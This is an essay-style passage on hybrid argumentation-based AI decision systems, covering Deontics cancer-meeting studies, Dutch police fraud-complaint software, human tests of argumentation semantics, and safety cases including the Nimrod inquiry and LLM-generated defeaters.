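The closest study to a clinical trial of a hybrid system is one of PROSAIC-DS, which is used for prostate cancer. Software from the company Deontics produces its treatment advice by weighing arguments drawn from guidelines. A machine-learned decision tree identifies patients whose cases are simple enough to skip the cancer team's meeting.

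Khattak, Ruta and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence‐driven streamlining of prostate cancer multidisciplinary team recommendations*, first ran the system on 287 past patients. Its recommendations matched those of a panel of specialists 92% of the time, compared with 53% for the original meetings' recommendations. A gap that wide may partly reflect different standards or changes in practice, as well as mistakes in the original recommendations.

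Khattak and colleagues then followed 416 new patients, 355 of whom they could evaluate. The system's advice matched the meeting's for 85.6% of these patients, leaving about 51 disagreements. Among the 93 patients selected by the tree, agreement rose to 97.8%, with only two disagreements. The learned part was therefore useful for finding the patients for whom the advice was least controversial. But 93 patients are too few to rule out a disagreement rate of about 7%. Khattak and colleagues also say that 33.8% of patients could skip the meeting, although 93 is only 26% of 355.

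In this design, the learned component decides whether a group of doctors will discuss the patient, but it doesn't supply an argument about treatment. If a man asks why nobody discussed his case, he won't find the reason in the arguments for his treatment, so the hospital also needs to keep a record of his path through the tree.

Agreement with a meeting is also a modest goal. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* (Patkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2011) mentions concerns about the lack of good evidence that the meetings improve care. The Health Research Authority's *PROSAIC-DS*, an official summary of the project, describes the system as feasible, safe and effective, but reports that the research was inconclusive about whether the system made the meetings follow best practice more closely, one of the project's stated aims.

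### Arguments against machine learning

*Breast Cancer Decision Support* (Khanbhai, Patkar and colleagues, 2024) compared Deontics with Watson for Oncology, a machine learning system that IBM discontinued in 2021. It used records of 208 patients whose breast cancer hadn't spread to other organs. A panel of two surgeons and two oncologists decided the correct treatment.

| Patients | Deontics agreed with the panel | Watson agreed with the panel |
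|---|---|---|
| All | 98% | 92% |
| 165 patients judged simple enough to skip the meeting | 98.8% | 78.8% |

These figures favor explicit arguments, but the comparison was unfair to Watson. The panel updated its decisions in 2023, and Deontics used that year's guidelines, while Watson's advice dated from 2020. The panel also knew what both systems had recommended. Patkar is the chief medical officer of Deontics.

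Watson's two agreement figures can't come from the same comparison. The 92% comes from the earlier study at Guy's, where Watson agreed with the panel on 197 of 213 patients and disagreed on 16. The 78.8% means 35 disagreements among only 165 of those patients. Watson originally agreed on only 182 of the 213. The earlier study reached 197 without changing Watson itself, by counting another 15 as agreements because the differences came from American practice.

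People can probably update written guidelines more easily than they can retrain a model. That advantage would also apply to the hand-written part of a hybrid system.

Khanbhai and colleagues list five patients for whom Deontics failed. Three had cancer that had come back, which the encoded guidelines didn't cover, one had a rare type of tumour, and one fell under an American guideline that recommended chemotherapy when the local one did not. The first four cases were outside what the system could argue about, like the hazards that have no scheme in ProCLAIM. A safer design would detect such patients and send them to the meeting.

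In 2024, Guy's was planning to use Deontics in all its prostate and breast cancer meetings. That August, Health Technology Wales' *Deontics Cancer MDT solution* (2024) reported on a search for evidence on Deontics and similar systems. Based on the findings, the agency decided not to proceed to a full appraisal.

### How the Dutch police handle online fraud

The Dutch police receive about 40,000 complaints a year about fraud in online trade, according to *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2020). Not all of these complaints involve a crime, since a parcel may simply be late. The police therefore use a program to work out whether a complaint describes fraud.

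The person first describes what happened in ordinary Dutch. Software extracts facts from the text, and a set of rules turns the facts into arguments. If the facts don't settle the question, the program asks for more. Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2018) chose this combination because the police need reasons that make legal sense, and a pattern in past reports isn't one. Their simplified example has four rules:

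1. If the goods haven't arrived and the buyer has waited long enough, the seller didn't send them.
2. If the seller gave a false location, there was deception.
3. If the seller used a false website, there was deception.
4. If the buyer paid, the seller didn't send the goods and there was deception, it was fraud.

Suppose a man writes that he paid for concert tickets that never came. The program might ask how long he has waited and whether the website was fake. If he has waited long enough and the website was fake, rule 4 applies. The program doesn't need to ask where the seller is, because the answer couldn't change the conclusion under these rules. It can also stop early if he says he never paid, since rule 4 then can't apply.

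Odekerken and colleagues call a conclusion *stable* if no further information can change it. The real system has 43 rules, all of which allow exceptions, and can ask about 30 facts, according to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024). It stops asking once its conclusions on all seven topics are stable.

This is the problem of the two antibiotics on a larger scale. If each of the 30 facts can be true or false, there are over a billion combinations. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) shows that detecting stability is coNP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every set of rules. The police system uses a faster approximation. It sometimes fails to detect that a conclusion is stable, which leads to unnecessary questions, but it never labels an unstable conclusion stable, so it doesn't cause premature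 verdicts.

That guarantee applies only after the software has extracted the facts. If it reads "I haven't paid" as "I paid", it can reach a stable conclusion that is wrong. Stability makes this mistake harder to catch, because the software stops asking the questions that might have exposed it. A hospital could use the method to decide which tests a donor lung still needs, but someone should confirm any extracted fact that the conclusion depends on. Misreading a scan report can kill a patient, a more serious harm than the time or money a victim may lose when the software misreads a complaint.

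The police have built several other programs of this kind. One helps to identify fraudulent web shops, and *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) uses an altered version of it as an example. In that version, a complaint suggests that a shop is fraudulent unless the customer has withdrawn it, but a withdrawn complaint still counts if the police already know the shop's owner. A contrastive explanation gives the analyst the reasons the program classified the shop as fraudulent instead of honest, so it can leave out everything that doesn't affect that choice.

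The researchers altered the example partly because they couldn't publish the real system. Police analysts can inspect the system's reasons, but a shopkeeper or a journalist can't check whether its rules are fair. Argument-based systems can be audited, but only if whoever controls them allows it.

The police have also worked on a version for web shops that uses past cases. It suggests facts for the analyst to double-check because correcting them could change the decision. The analyst can also add new kinds of fact when fraudsters change their methods. Odekerken (2025) develops the theory behind such systems in a doctoral thesis that the police partly funded.

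Members of the public seem to value being given reasons. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues ran two experiments and stated the result in their title, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*. Higher trust may persuade more victims to use the system, but it may also lead someone to give up when the system wrongly tells them their case isn't fraud.

### Do people weigh arguments as the formulas do?

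An argument graph is easier to check if its verdicts match what people would conclude from the same arguments. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested the simplest case in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. Participants judged a conclusion on its own, then with an objection to it, and then with a reply that defeated the objection. Their confidence in the conclusion fell when they saw the objection and recovered only partly when they saw the reply.

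Grounded semantics doesn't predict this lasting doubt. In the smoker's lung example, once the reply about COPD defeats the smoking objection, the transplant is accepted as if nobody had objected. Scores come closer to how people react. If the transplant starts at 0.5, the objection at 0.9 and the reply at 0.8, DF-QuAD lowers the transplant to 0.05 after the objection and raises it only to 0.41 after the reply.

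Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used more complicated graphs in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*. They wrote 12 sets of three to eight arguments about a fictional situation, and showed participants both the text and a drawing of the attacks. Grounded semantics and CF2 were the two best predictors of what people accepted. CF2 is a less cautious rule that can accept some arguments even when they attack one another in a circle. Some participants seemed to follow a simple strategy that matched grounded semantics, and others a more demanding one that matched CF2.

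So there is no single human standard for a semantics to match, and a surgeon may reasonably disagree with a verdict while accepting every argument in the graph. The experiments also used small graphs, so they are no evidence that anyone could follow the 900-case graphs that AA-CBR built from pictures. A semantics that matches people's judgements could also match their mistakes, so these results show how understandable a verdict is but don't show whether it is correct.

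Explanations may not improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI's recommendations with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of the people and the AI. The study did not use argument graphs, but a graph that ends in "transplant" could have the same effect.

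Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Towards the New XAI*. Their system gave participants evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. These participants made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. But they were also slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

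This result is the most direct support for showing both sides, and it suggests that a hybrid should show its arguments before its verdict, or give no verdict at all. TADS and MATE do the opposite by marking or ranking the options. However, the evidence in the experiment didn't come from an argument graph, so the result supports displaying both sides but not the argumentation semantics. For donor lungs, the increase in ignored advice is also a drawback, because a surgeon who ignores a sound argument for using a lung may waste it.

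The design is still new, and Yin and colleagues count only a handful of systems that use it. One of these uses an LLM to produce the evidence on each side in conversation. In law, where argument is already part of the work, Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing with real courts among the open challenges.

### A safety case for a system with a trained component

A trial can show that a system helped a particular group of people, but a hospital still has to decide whether to use it. In industries such as aviation, railways and nuclear power, companies often have to justify such a decision with a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

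A safety case has a claim at the top, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for those. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The invented example below covers one part of a safety case for the CT classifier that looks for emphysema in donor lungs.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The system is safe enough to advise surgeons on donor lungs at this hospital |
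| Supporting claim | The classifier misses severe emphysema in fewer than 2% of the lungs that have it |
| Evidence | In a test on 150 lungs with severe emphysema, it missed none |
| Defeater | All the test scans came from one model of scanner, and the hospital has since bought another |
| Reply | In a second test, on 30 such lungs scanned with the new machine, it also missed none |

With no misses in 150 lungs, the true miss rate is probably below 2% (with 95% confidence). The defeater is that this result may not apply to the new scanner. The reply is based on 30 lungs with no misses, which weakens the defeater, but the true rate could still be nearly 10%. The claim of 2% therefore remains unproved for this hospital.

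The safety case looks like the graph for a single donor lung, and the same methods could represent it, but it covers every patient the system will advise on rather than just one. A safety case for a hybrid would therefore also need to show that the system rarely omits a fatal objection, that its base scores lead to safe verdicts, that surgeons notice its mistakes, and that a revision for one patient doesn't endanger others.

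### The Nimrod and the danger of paper safety

A safety case can also hide a danger. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe.

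The review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and hadn't made this clear to its customer. The organisations that should have checked the work didn't do so properly.

All of this could happen with a hybrid. An argument graph could mark a hazard as answered when nobody had examined the answer. A hospital that had used a system for years without a known death might assume it was safe, even though its records would never show the deaths of patients for whom the system had wrongly refused lungs. One advantage of graphs over a long report is that a program can list every hazard without a reply. The Nimrod's open hazards should have been easy to find that way, if people had entered them honestly.

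Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. They look for evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*, and to begin while they can still change the design. She points out that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

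In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the problem of bias by asking the writers of a safety case to search for defeaters, record them and answer each one. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" to remind people what they were for.

Defeaters are a good answer to the first objection if the people looking for them want to find them. A supplier looking for defeaters in its own product may write down only doubts that it can easily answer, so an independent reviewer should do some of the searching. ArgLLM and similar systems partly avoid this bias by always prompting for an argument against the claim, but that argument may not be the most important one.

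Leveson's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Serious accidents are rare, and companies that write careful safety cases probably also do careful engineering, so comparing accident rates would prove little. Hybrids may be easier to study, since a hospital makes the same kind of decision many times. It could have one team review a system with its safety case and another team review the same system without it, then count how many planted faults each team finds.

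### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident people should be in a safety case, much as a QBAF calculates the strength of a proposal. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined their methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The inventors had usually supported a method with an example in which it gave a sensible answer, but had rarely tested it in an experiment or on past cases. Graydon and Holloway looked for and found examples in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should rely on such numbers to approve a critical system until someone had validated them.

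They didn't test DF-QuAD or quadratic energy, so their results don't refute either formula. But their testing method also applies to these formulas, which fail in some cases, such as the cancerous lung that quadratic energy would accept. A designer should look for such cases before choosing a formula, rather than rely on one example that comes out right.

The builder of a new aircraft can't check a confidence of 0.9 against the results of a thousand similar aircraft, but the developers of a system that advises on thousands of patients can compare its scores with the patients' outcomes, where these are known. This lets them validate scores for individual decisions, but it doesn't help them validate a single number for the safety of the whole system.

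### Safety cases written or criticised by LLMs

LLMs can now draft safety cases too. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill in safety case templates for particular systems. The results generally followed the templates, but the models had trouble with some relations between the parts and did worse than human experts. Odu and colleagues recommend that people and LLMs share the work. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

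*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) does the opposite and uses an LLM to attack the safety case, prompting it for defeaters to the case's claims. In initial tests on two systems, the LLM found defeaters that experts had already identified and some plausible new ones.

For safety decisions, it is better to start by using LLMs to criticise arguments than to write them. If an LLM suggests a foolish objection, an engineer wastes a few minutes dismissing it. If it writes a fluent but wrong argument that a hazard is under control, a tired reviewer may accept it, leaving the hospital to rely on a flawed safety case, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. A long list of foolish objections could also exhaust the reviewer, so developers should report how many of an LLM's suggestions were worth investigating as well as how many known defeaters it found.
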